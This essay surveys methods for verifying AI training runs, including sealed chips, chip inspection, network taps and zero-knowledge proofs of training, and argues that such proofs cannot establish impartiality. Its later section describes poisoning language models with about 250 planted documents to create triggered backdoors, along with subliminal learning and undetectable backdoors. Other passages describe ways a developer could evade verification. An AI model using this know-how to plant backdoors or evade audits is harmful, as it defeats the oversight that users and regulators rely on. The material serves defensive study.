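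A developer with the signing key extracted from a single chip could sign the measurement of the declared program without running it, and so attest to a training run that never took place. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one. The chip's maker can revoke the key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

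The verifier also has to trust the maker to design the chip properly, protect its own keys, and not certify fake chips. For the 10,000 raters, trusting the chip maker is probably better than trusting the developer, as long as the maker has no stake in the claim. Rival states are in a harder position, since only a handful of companies make these chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks that rely on the chips themselves.

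### How far sealed chips cover training

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) named scale as the central limitation because the products it reviewed did not yet support work shared between several GPUs. Such support now exists within a single machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on eight GPUs with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on lengthened a training step for a model with 41 billion weights from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, a slowdown of 13%. The slowdown was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size, and 24% when they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells such systems, and they measured speed but did not test security.

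The extra time goes into encrypting traffic between GPUs, while the arithmetic inside each GPU is as fast as before. Traffic between machines, which large runs also need, is a bigger problem. With protection on, a network card cannot write directly into GPU memory, so the data has to pass through both machines' CPUs on an encrypted path. That path carries about 10 gigabytes a second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit network link can carry. The study did not measure how much this would slow a large run, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, which would fill 2,048 eight-GPU machines.

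A new standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange protected data directly, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used do not support it yet. For now, sealed chips could plausibly attest a short finishing stage on one machine, such as the 100 steps on the ratings, but *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the chips as typically unsuitable for practical large-scale training.

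### Accounting for every chip

A sealed chip can attest what it did, but the developer may own other chips. Yonadav Shavit addressed this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which set out an inspection scheme in 2023:

1. Control software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints.
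3. The inspector picks chips at random and collects the hashes of the saved weights.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a matching transcript. The two sides then check, with methods like proof-of-learning, that training according to the transcript would have produced those weights.
5. Countries that make chips keep track of who owns them, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Saved weights without a transcript reveal an undeclared run. If a company uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for such a run, an inspector who checks 300 chips at random has about a 5% chance of missing all 1,000, by the same formula as for sampled training steps. If the run used only eight chips, the chance of missing it would be about 98%. If the run was short, even a chip that took part might not have saved any weights.

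Shavit excluded small runs because policing them would mean monitoring people's personal computers. He acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

Baker and colleagues think that states should not rely on any single method. They propose six, each of which could eventually give meaningful evidence without the others:

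| Method | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips record their own activity | One side may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place | Checking the declared work probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
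| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The last three need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

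### Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's design

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), combine network taps with zero-knowledge proofs. Nobody has built the system, and its costs at full scale are estimates. The developer would do the following:

1. Before training, it writes a specification of one training step, which lists every operation, the number formats, the way the machines exchange data, and the seeds. It publishes a hash that commits it to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification itself stays private, because it describes the model's design.
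2. It configures its software so that every operation gives the same bits when repeated.
3. During the run, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this means hashing about 35 gigabytes per step. The developer publishes the roots in a chain.
4. Devices on the connections between machines hash the traffic that passes.
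5. The developer stores the weights from the last 100 steps, about 81 terabytes, so that it can repeat any of these steps on request. For older steps it needs either far more storage or an exact replay from a checkpoint.

The fourth item matters because all the other evidence comes from the developer, who could invent a consistent set of hashes for computations that never happened. In the stronger version, the auditor installs its own device, which only monitors network traffic. In the weaker version, a network card with signed software reports the hashes, so the auditor has to trust the card's maker.

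Keeping the specification private protects trade secrets, but it also prevents the auditor from seeing whether the seeds came from a public randomness beacon, so the developer would have to prove that as well.

### Checking a few thousand entries of a matrix

Once the auditor signs the latest link in the chain of hashes, the developer can no longer change it. The auditor then reveals a randomly chosen step, operation within that step, and set of entries in the operation's result. The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the calculation on its GPUs, and feeds the relevant numbers into a proof program. The proof shows that these numbers belong to the published roots and produce the committed result for each chosen entry.

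Earlier proofs of training used a fixed-point copy of the run. Here the constraints describe the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, which multiplies 16-bit numbers, adds each product to a 32-bit total and rounds, so the proof covers the model that the developer actually trained. Each multiplication with its addition takes about 90 constraints. Freivalds' quick check of a whole matrix product no longer works, because it compares two ways of doing the same calculation, and rounding makes the results differ slightly even when the developer is honest. The proof therefore has to go through the chosen entries one at a time.

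The formula for sampling training steps also applies to these entries. If 1% of them are wrong and the auditor checks 4,605, the chance of missing every wrong one is below 10⁻²⁰.

This figure is less reassuring than it seems because it applies to a deviation of 1%, which is about 336,000 of the 33.6 million entries in a result with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns. If the developer altered only 0.01%, or about 3,400 entries, the change would escape detection 63% of the time. To be as certain of catching a deviation of 0.1% as one of 1%, the auditor would have to check 46,052 entries, ten times as many. The probability also applies only to operations the auditor picks, and most operations in the run will never be picked.

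### Three kinds of proof

The developer produces the genesis proof before the run begins. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer carries out one complete training step on them, then proves that the documents belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. The developer cannot prepare the result in advance because it does not know which documents the auditor will choose. The proof links the secret specification to a calculation that the developer's hardware has performed. It does not show where the starting weights came from, so the auditor still needs to check separately that the developer had not already trained them on other data.

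In-training step proofs check randomly chosen operations, and the auditor can demand them many times, during the run or afterwards. The published roots link these checks together. The output of one layer must have the same root as the input of the next, and the root of the new weights must follow from the old weights and the gradients. Results sent between machines must also match the network device's hash. Proving one operation would take about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $12, while proving a whole step would take seven hours and cost about $14,000.

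With an ex-ante attestation, the developer publishes a limit before training starts and proves at each checked step that it has kept to it. For a limit on the total amount of computing, each proof contains a running count:

C(t) = C(t − 1) + c(t), with C(t) ≤ limit

where c(t) is the number of arithmetic operations that the specification implies for step t. A developer that goes over the limit cannot produce the next valid proof. This would suit laws such as the EU's AI Act, which sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for its strictest category of general-purpose models and relies on developers to report their own totals. Developers could also promise not to use reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier would flag no more than a stated share of their documents.

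Large violations of a computing limit would be easy to detect. If the developer took more steps than it declared, the network devices would count more exchanges between machines than the published chain allows. If it trained on twice the declared amount of data, half of the steps would use documents missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of exposing this. For the same chance, the auditor needs 49 checks with 10% extra data and about 4,600 with 0.1%. A few poisoned documents would be as hard to find as in any training log that the verifier only samples.

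### Two per cent or 500,000 times

| Part of the overhead | Share of a $100 million run | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% | Estimate for a faster program than the one tested |
| Proofs for the auditor | About 0.33% | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
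| Storing weights | Below 0.1% | Calculated |

The total is between about 2% and 10%. By contrast, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at around 500,000 times the training. At that rate, proving a $77 million run would cost about $39 trillion.

The estimates differ mainly in how much of the computation is proved. The higher one describes existing systems, which prove every operation. Based on Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' figures, proving every entry of every matrix product in one step of a 405-billion-weight model would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. At the speed they assume, 1,024 GPUs would need more than 170 years. Checking only 4,605 entries of most products reduces the total to 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, which takes the seven hours.

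That is still too expensive to do for every step. If a run of 100,000 steps costs $100 million, each step costs $1,000 and its proof costs 14 times as much. The auditor therefore also samples steps. In the proposal's example, the auditor makes 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of a layer in one direction, 100 checks of chains of six layers and ten checks of complete steps, for about $326,000.

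The two estimates are therefore for different guarantees. A proof of every operation would reveal a change to even a single document. Under the sampled scheme, ten complete checks among 100,000 steps have a one-in-10,000 chance of including a particular false step. The 10,000 partial checks help less than their number suggests, because GPUs training on an undeclared document still multiply the matrices correctly. Only a check that traces the inputs back to the committed dataset will find the problem.

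### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would be mid-2029. They think special verification chips would take six to ten years. The riskiest problem is the backward pass. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic, and the first target is a model with only a million weights. If they find a fundamental obstacle, they will have to redesign the system.

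The order in which NVIDIA's communication software sends the bytes of a matrix depends on its settings, so an auditor cannot yet reliably match the network traffic to the developer's hashes. The network devices also cannot monitor traffic between GPUs inside one machine. In large runs, those GPUs often split single layers between them, and the available repeatable settings then reduce communication speed by at least 64%. The overhead in the table does not include this slowdown, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid with a custom program.

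Faulty hardware also complicates exact checks. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong result without raising an error, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of ten million GPU-hours. These errors could cause an honest developer to fail a check, and a dishonest developer could pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. These models select which of their smaller networks to use as they run, so a specification cannot list the exact operations beforehand. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the developer would also have to prove how the model produced its answers and where the scores for those answers came from. If the scores came from a second model trained on people's ratings, that model would need its own proof of training. So the design excludes the stage in which developers usually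 apply ratings like the 10,000 in the example.

### Small runs and later changes

The afternoon of extra training on shareholders' ratings could run on a single machine. The network devices would record nothing, because no data would travel between machines, and a random inspection of chips would almost certainly miss the training.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. If the verifier asks, the developer has to show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. An undeclared model is of little use to anyone outside until its weights or answers leave the data centre, and they would have to pass through the gateway. The proposal is a schematic design, and the developer could still try to hide a small file inside a declared one.

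*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether the electric current a GPU draws can expose training hidden inside a declared service that answers users' questions. Such measurements are coarse. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that this can be an advantage between rival states, because a power meter reveals few commercial secrets. It also considers outside measurements likely to be harder for a state to manipulate than statements from chips in its own data centre.

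Customers can protect themselves against later changes to a model they use, because any further training changes the weights and the developer could no longer prove that the registered model produced a reply. For customers willing to trust the chip maker, attestation adds far less overhead than a FlashProve proof. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of only about 1 to 3% for answering questions inside a sealed GPU. Neither method would reveal the copy that the developer sold to the government, because that buyer knows what it bought, so an employee who took part might be the only witness.

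### Prototypes and plans in 2026

Most of the practical work in 2026 was on prototypes. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the companies Amodo and Lucid Computing and the research organisation RAND were hiring people to build verification systems, and the workshop's organisers offered small research grants.

Industry standards moved faster, but for purposes other than training. In August the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes as a hardware-backed record of what an AI agent did, including the software and tools it used. OPAQUE, which developed TRACE, also released the standard that Help Net Security examined, which unlocks a model's weights only on approved hardware. A developer could use the same kind of attestation for a training program.

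In August, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, urged the US government to speed up verification technology so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* mentions no checks on training and quotes President Trump ruling out any slowdown.

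War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a stricter agreement that might require both countries to declare every training run above a certain size. It mainly argues that each extra measure of assurance may also expose valuable secrets, so better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. The article compares this with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The United States wanted seven inspections a year because earthquakes could look like underground tests, while the Soviet Union offered three because inspectors could also be spies. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

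## What a valid proof leaves unproved about impartiality

Suppose a developer adopts every safeguard and all of them work. It commits to its code and data before training, takes its seed from a public beacon, proves every training step and accounts for every chip. Outsiders can then be nearly certain that the declared procedure produced the released weights.

Whether a model is impartial between its builders and everyone else depends on what the training code does and whose data it uses. A proof of execution shows only that the declared code ran on the declared data. If a developer declares a program that ignores its data and always produces a model that praises the builders, a run of that program has a valid proof too.

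### Each rating counted once

Few developers would declare such a program, but one that looks fair can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer asks 10,000 people to choose between two answers, A and B, to a disputed political question. It declares that it will count each person's choice once and train the model to give the more popular answer. It recruits people through its own newsletter, and subscribers invite their friends. As a result, half of the raters belong to the builders' circle of employees, investors, their friends, and admirers of the company. This circle makes up only 1% of the public, and 90% of its members prefer A, compared with 30% of everyone else.

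Answer A's share of the ratings is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

If each group counted in proportion to its share of the public, A would get

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 30% = 30.6%

The model therefore learns to give answer A, although more than two thirds of the public prefer B.

Every check passes. Every rater's receipt matches the published Merkle root, and anyone who repeats the run gets the same weights. The zero-knowledge proof is valid because the developer did exactly what it declared. Inspectors find no undeclared runs, and users can verify that the replies they receive come from the committed model.

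The size of the tilt is

(circle's share of raters − circle's share of the public) × (support for A in the circle − support elsewhere)

which here is 0.49 × 60, or 29.4 percentage points. The tilt would be zero if the circle had the same share of the raters as of the public, or if it had the same opinions as everyone else. The circle's share of the public is a fact about the world outside the developer's computers, so a proof of what those computers did cannot supply it. The circle does not even need half of the raters. Any share above one third gives A a majority.

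The tilt may be accidental, since a newsletter is a cheap way to find volunteers, or it may be deliberate. The proof is the same in both cases. Kroll and colleagues use "masking" for intentional discrimination disguised as unintentional discrimination, for example by skewing the training data.

They also give a real example of skewed records. Between 2004 and 2012, 83% of the people New York police stopped and frisked were black or Hispanic, in a city where these groups made up 52% of residents. A program trained on those records to choose whom to stop could direct officers to the same groups again. A proof that the program was trained on exactly those records would not make it fairer.

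### Procedural regularity and the visa lottery

*Accountable Algorithms*, which Kroll and colleagues published in a law review in 2017, separates the part of fairness that cryptography can guarantee from the part that it can't. The part it can guarantee is procedural regularity. Each person can know that the authority applied the same rule to her as to everyone else, and that nobody designed the rule to disadvantage her in particular. The idea comes from the American constitutional principle of due process, under which laws must apply generally and not single out individuals. For a computer system, the article turns it into four requirements:

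- The authority used the same policy for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the policy before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

To meet these requirements without publishing everything, the authority commits separately to its policy, the inputs of a case and the decision. It then proves in zero knowledge that applying the policy to the inputs gives the decision. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the authority to open the commitments. An authority that refuses can expect the court to assume the worst about the contents.

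The article's main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. Applicants have reasons to doubt the lottery. The government first announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management, and some people suspect that it favours its friends. Winners can also face reprisals at home from people who take a visa as a sign of secret collaboration with the United States.

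Publishing the program would not settle these doubts. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so a second run would pick different winners. The State Department can't publish the list of applicants either, because many want to keep their applications private. If it replaced names with record numbers, an official could draw the winning numbers first and assign them to favoured people afterwards.

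Kroll and colleagues propose this procedure instead:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
2. It also publishes a commitment to all the application data.
3. It creates the random seed with outside help, for example by combining a number that it published in advance with numbers from a public ceremony and a hash of each application. This prevents it from choosing winners by rearranging the applications.
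4. It announces the winners, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software picked them from the committed applications.
5. An oversight body checks that the software follows the law.

A winner could then show suspicious neighbours that she had just been lucky. But the department could still enter invented applicants and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it liked. The article describes preventing this as technically difficult and points to methods from verifiable voting. AI developers who collect ratings have the same problem with invented raters.

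Even a perfect lottery of this kind satisfies only the regularity requirement, which, in the article's words, does not "guarantee that such practices are themselves good policy". Software verification has the same limit, because it shows that a program matches its specification, which may still be unlawful or unacceptable to the public. A physical draw can also go wrong without tampering. The lottery of 1969 decided by birthday which American men the army would draft, and researchers later found that men born in some months were more likely to be picked than men born in others.

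In the visa lottery, Congress wrote the rule and the State Department only carries it out. Someone from a country that already sends many immigrants may think it unfair that she cannot enter the lottery, but her complaint is with Congress, and voters can replace its members. An AI developer, however, usually writes the rule, chooses the raters and runs the program itself, so a proof that it followed its own rule settles much less than the same proof from the State Department would.

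### Why reading the files may not reveal a tilt

If the developer published its code and data, outsiders could look for bias, but in the ratings example they would probably not find it. The code counts each rating once, and the data might list each rater's age and region, but no column would show which raters belong to the builders' circle. More generally, Kroll and colleagues note that even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from its source code. They add that in machine learning the code contains only the method of learning, while the decision rule comes from the data.

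No one person could read all the data used to train a large model. A dataset of 260 billion tokens contains roughly 200 billion words, which would take one reader about 6,500 working years. Yet a very small part of the data can change the model's behaviour. Poisoning a model means planting documents in its training data for this purpose, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving larger models proportionally more text. About 250 planted documents created a backdoor at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

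If the documents in such a dataset average 1,000 tokens, an auditor who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one of the 250. An AI system could read every document, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, people would have to examine 260,000 false alarms.

These were narrow backdoors. In the main experiments the trigger made the model produce gibberish, and in others it made the model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive the finishing stages that developers apply to commercial models. They also did not test whether 250 documents can shift a model's opinions in ordinary conversation. Such a shift would be easier to detect, because testers could measure it without knowing a trigger.

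If the planted documents are part of the declared data, commitments and proofs of training offer no protection against them, because the proof confirms that the model trained on those documents.

Harmful data may also look harmless to a careful reader. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love cats and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained only on those lists sometimes came to favour cats too. The researchers had removed everything but the numbers, so an auditor would have found no mention of cats.

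Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also usually faded when the model's opening instructions differed from those used in training. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% for the original model.

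Their results make hidden traits in the data less worrying for large training runs. However, the effect occurs with LoRA, which is also the kind of language-model training that is closest to being practical to prove today. Nief and colleagues also worked only with open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but the explanation remains untested there because the company does not publish the details of its fine-tuning.

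Even complete access to a model and its data does not always reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The paper proves that for some simple kinds of model, the company can do this while using exactly the algorithm and data the bank prescribed, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Even if the bank examines the weights, the data and the random numbers, it cannot detect the backdoor unless it can solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

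Proofs of training defend against this attack, provided that the company does not control the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply it, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate it jointly. But they point out that this covers only companies that do the computing to a customer's specification, and they leave to future work the harder case where the company also contributes its expertise. That case includes AI developers that design their own training procedures and then declare them.

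*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a more recent paper, shows a limit on what an attacker can hide in the data alone. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels, or target responses, on poisoned examples. If training on these examples teaches the model the hidden rule, anyone with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule through the same training. Attackers therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for defenders to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted recovery.

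The defender in this argument has full access to the model and a set of examples already sorted by whether they trigger the backdoor. An auditor who does not yet suspect a backdoor has no such set. The proof also does not cover tampering with randomness or changing the weights directly. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI systems, describes the auditing of training data as "significantly underdeveloped". It lists as an open problem whether defenders who already know which behaviour they are looking for can reliably find the documents that caused it.

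### Secrecy against scrutiny

Zero-knowledge proofs make scrutiny even harder, because they are designed partly to hide information. A developer can publish its training code and hide only the data and weights, or it can hide the code too and publish only a commitment to it. If it hides the code, outsiders couldn't tell whether the program counts every rating once or counts the builders' ratings twice, because they would see commitments and a valid proof either way.

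Kroll and colleagues think that some secrecy is justified. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them. Lenders have trade secrets, and their customers have a right to privacy. The article proposes a public examination program. The decision maker proves in zero knowledge that running this program on the secret policy would show that the policy has a certain property. For example, a lender could prove that its policy never reads an applicant's race, or that reversing an applicant's gender would not have changed the decision.

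Such an examination detects only what its designers thought to look for. The program in the ratings example would pass, because it never reads whether a rater belongs to the builders' circle. According to the article, ignoring a sensitive attribute is not enough, because other information can stand in for it. Average time in a job, for instance, can stand in for sex, because it is lower for women if more of them leave to have children.

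Hiding the raters' individual answers does much less harm than hiding the rule for recruiting and weighting raters. The developer can keep each person's choice private and still publish how it recruited and weighted people, along with the totals. Someone who objects to recruiting through a newsletter needs to know that the developer did so, but not how any particular subscriber voted.

A developer could therefore publish the parts of its procedure that determine whose views count and keep the engineering secret. The boundary is not always clear, though. A filter that removes "low-quality" web pages is an engineering tool, but it also determines whose writing the model learns from, and publishing its exact rules would help spammers get past it.

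An inspector could examine the secret parts on the public's behalf, and the commitments would guarantee that the inspector saw the code that ran. The public would still have to trust the inspector's judgement. Kroll and colleagues note that courts are generally badly equipped to evaluate software, and suggest appointing technical experts to help them.

### A first program that nobody wants to fight over

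Impartiality matters most if a program is supposed to act for all of humanity and its first version may shape everything afterwards. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed such a program for an AI far more capable than people. The AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where these imagined wishes agree. Yudkowsky preferred this to giving the AI a list of moral principles, because he thought programmers would get some of them wrong. The imagined wishes could also lead the AI to rewrite or replace its own program. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, recommends this goal only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated aims.

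Yudkowsky wanted, among other things, to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the first program, which he calls the initial dynamic. He writes that the programmers do not deserve "to cast a vote larger than anyone else". To find rules that meet this standard, he imagines that al-Qaeda's programmers are building the AI and asks what advice he would want them to follow. He cannot tell them to hand the world to him, so he needs a general principle, which he should then follow himself.

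If rival governments agreed on the text of such a program, each would still want to build the AI first, for fear that another government would run a different program. A proof of execution could show that the builder had run the agreed program. That would remove one strong reason to fight, if inspectors could also rule out a second, undeclared AI.

A proof could also enforce several of Yudkowsky's more specific rules. He offers to choose the random seed by rolling thirteen dice, which have about 13 billion possible outcomes, enough to cover every 32-bit number. Rivals would want the seed to come from a public ceremony or a randomness beacon instead, and could then check that the program used it. He calls it "gerrymandering" to try many acceptable programs and keep the one that suits the programmer best. He would allow at most three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the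 future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6), while sixteen tries would give four bits. A public register of attempts would let outsiders count them.

Yudkowsky also forbids the programmers to adjust the program while it runs, but allows them to switch it off. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A proof could show that nobody had adjusted the program and that it had followed the judge's answer, but not that the judge had answered wisely.

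The agreed text would still contain choices that favour some people over others. It would have to define what it means for someone to have "known more", and how far into an imagined future to follow each person's wishes. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so somebody would have to decide how to measure the strength of a preference. He would start from the people alive today and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. He concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' choices will have huge effects whether they like it or not.

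His main answer is that the program can correct itself. Different reasonable starting points may lead to the same final program, in which case the early choices matter little. He does not claim to know that they will. If they lead to several acceptable outcomes, he is content with any of them, but a government that would do badly under one of them might not be.

The people a program consults may also fail to correct it if it consults them in a biased way. Suppose the developer with 10,000 ratings asks the raters whether it should weight their ratings to match the public. If each rater supports whichever method helps their preferred answer, 60% will vote against the change. Yudkowsky's program would have no sample to skew because it would consult all of humanity, but if it measured the strength of people's wishes in a biased way, the results could likewise favor keeping that measure.

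Nobody can yet test these worries, because the program does not exist. The essay deliberately leaves out the technical side.

### Publishing everything or proving a fairness property

The simplest response to hidden tilts is to demand that developers publish everything. Full publication greatly helps critics who have the money and motivation to look, and lets them repeat the run with changes. It would have exposed the tilt in the ratings example if the developer had recorded where it found each rater. But some private data can't be published, some backdoors stay hidden even after complete disclosure, and most of the people affected could not evaluate the files themselves.

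A developer can instead prove that its model or procedure satisfies a formal definition of fairness. A proof about a finished model depends on who chooses the definition and the test data, and a proof about the procedure has a similar weakness. Suppose the developer proves that it weighted the raters to match the public's ages and regions. Answer A still gets 60% if the builders' circle has members of all ages in every region.

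A better proof would show that the raters were invited at random. The developer could commit to a public register of adults and use a beacon to draw the people it invites. If everyone accepts, about 100 of the 10,000 raters will come from the builders' circle, and A will get 30.6%, give or take about half a percentage point. This works even if nobody suspects that the circle exists.

In practice many people will decline. If members of the circle are ten times as likely to accept as other people, they will make up about 9% of the raters, and A will get 35.5%. This tilts the result by five points instead of 29, and B still wins. Somebody also has to choose the register. A register of voters leaves out foreigners, and a list of the company's customers leaves out everyone who avoids its products. Kroll and colleagues leave such choices to policymakers, who must decide which properties a system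 should have before anyone can certify them.

### Letting rivals set the rules together

Rival parties can generate a fair seed together, but they may not be able to settle the rest of the procedure in the same way.

One honest contribution is enough to make a seed random, but not to make a rule impartial. For example, mixing a neutral group of raters with a biased one gives a biased group. If the developer and a consumer association each recruit half of the raters from their own supporters, the two biases cancel only by luck.

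Joint rule-making gives each party a reason to look for tricks that would harm it. An opponent of answer A who had a say in the recruitment would probably have objected to the newsletter. The parties should also agree on the rules before anyone knows which questions the raters will answer, because it is then harder to tell which rule will help whom.

People without a representative in the negotiations get no such protection, and broad agreements tend to leave the details open. Kroll and colleagues note that legislators often pass vague laws because they can find a majority for vague language but not for specific terms. A program cannot be vague, so the programmer makes the decision. Rival parties might agree to consult "a representative sample of the public" and leave the developer to decide whether that includes children or people without internet access.

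Yudkowsky says he does not know whether two AI projects that both wanted to avoid such a fight could agree on a first program. He thinks they could at least agree not to care which program they chose while neither knew which choice would favour it.

### Running the alternatives

Critics can also avoid having to agree on the best rule by running every rule that a reasonable person might defend. For the ratings, the results could look like this:

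| Rule for choosing and weighting raters | Circle's share of the count | Support for A |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, one vote each (the declared rule) | 50% | 60% |
| Newsletter, weighted by age and region | 50% | 60% |
| Random draw, circle ten times as likely to accept | 9% | 35.5% |
| Random draw from the company's customers, 10% of them in the circle | 10% | 36% |
| Random draw from all adults, everyone accepts | 1% | 30.6% |
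| Nobody from the circle | 0% | 30% |

Every rule that recruits beyond the newsletter reverses the result, so the developer would have to justify its choice of rule. If all the rules had given the same answer, the argument about recruitment would not have mattered for this question.

Opponents who can't agree on one rule may still agree on a list, because each can add its own entries. But ten independent yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations, and that many training runs are realistic only for a short finishing stage. The comparison also covers only the questions somebody thinks to test.

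A developer that sees all the results before choosing a rule can pick the rule that gives the result it wants. The parties should therefore agree in advance on what to do if the rules produce different answers. For instance, the model could explain both answers instead of giving one. Each run should also come with a proof or a repeatable log, because a developer could otherwise invent matching results to avoid a dispute.

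### Why the proof still matters

A fair rule does little good if the developer does not use it. Suppose the developer in the ratings example publishes a fair procedure with a random draw from all adults, announces that A received 30.6%, and then trains the model on the choices of its newsletter subscribers. Critics could study the published rule and find no fault in it, but a proof of training would expose the substitution, because the declared data would not produce the released weights.

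Kroll and colleagues point out that however openly an authority publishes a rule, people can still wonder whether it used the rule in their own case. They cite the American lottery Hot Lotto, where the published rule, a random draw, was fair. An employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association helped to defraud the lottery by installing software on the computer that drew the winning numbers and using what he learned to buy winning tickets. He received a ten-year prison sentence in 2015.

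A proof also makes a later complaint easier to settle. If a former employee reveals that the developer recruited half its raters through the newsletter, the commitment fixes which raters the claim covers, so the developer cannot substitute a more respectable list. Without a commitment, the two sides would first have to argue about what the training data was. This suits courts, which usually decide whether a rule was acceptable after someone has challenged it.

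The program in use can differ from the published rule without any bad intent. Many American states and counties are allowed to use only certified software in their voting machines. According to Kroll and colleagues, election officials have often installed newer, uncertified versions because they wanted the latest features or corrections. The machines then had genuine certificates for software they were no longer running.
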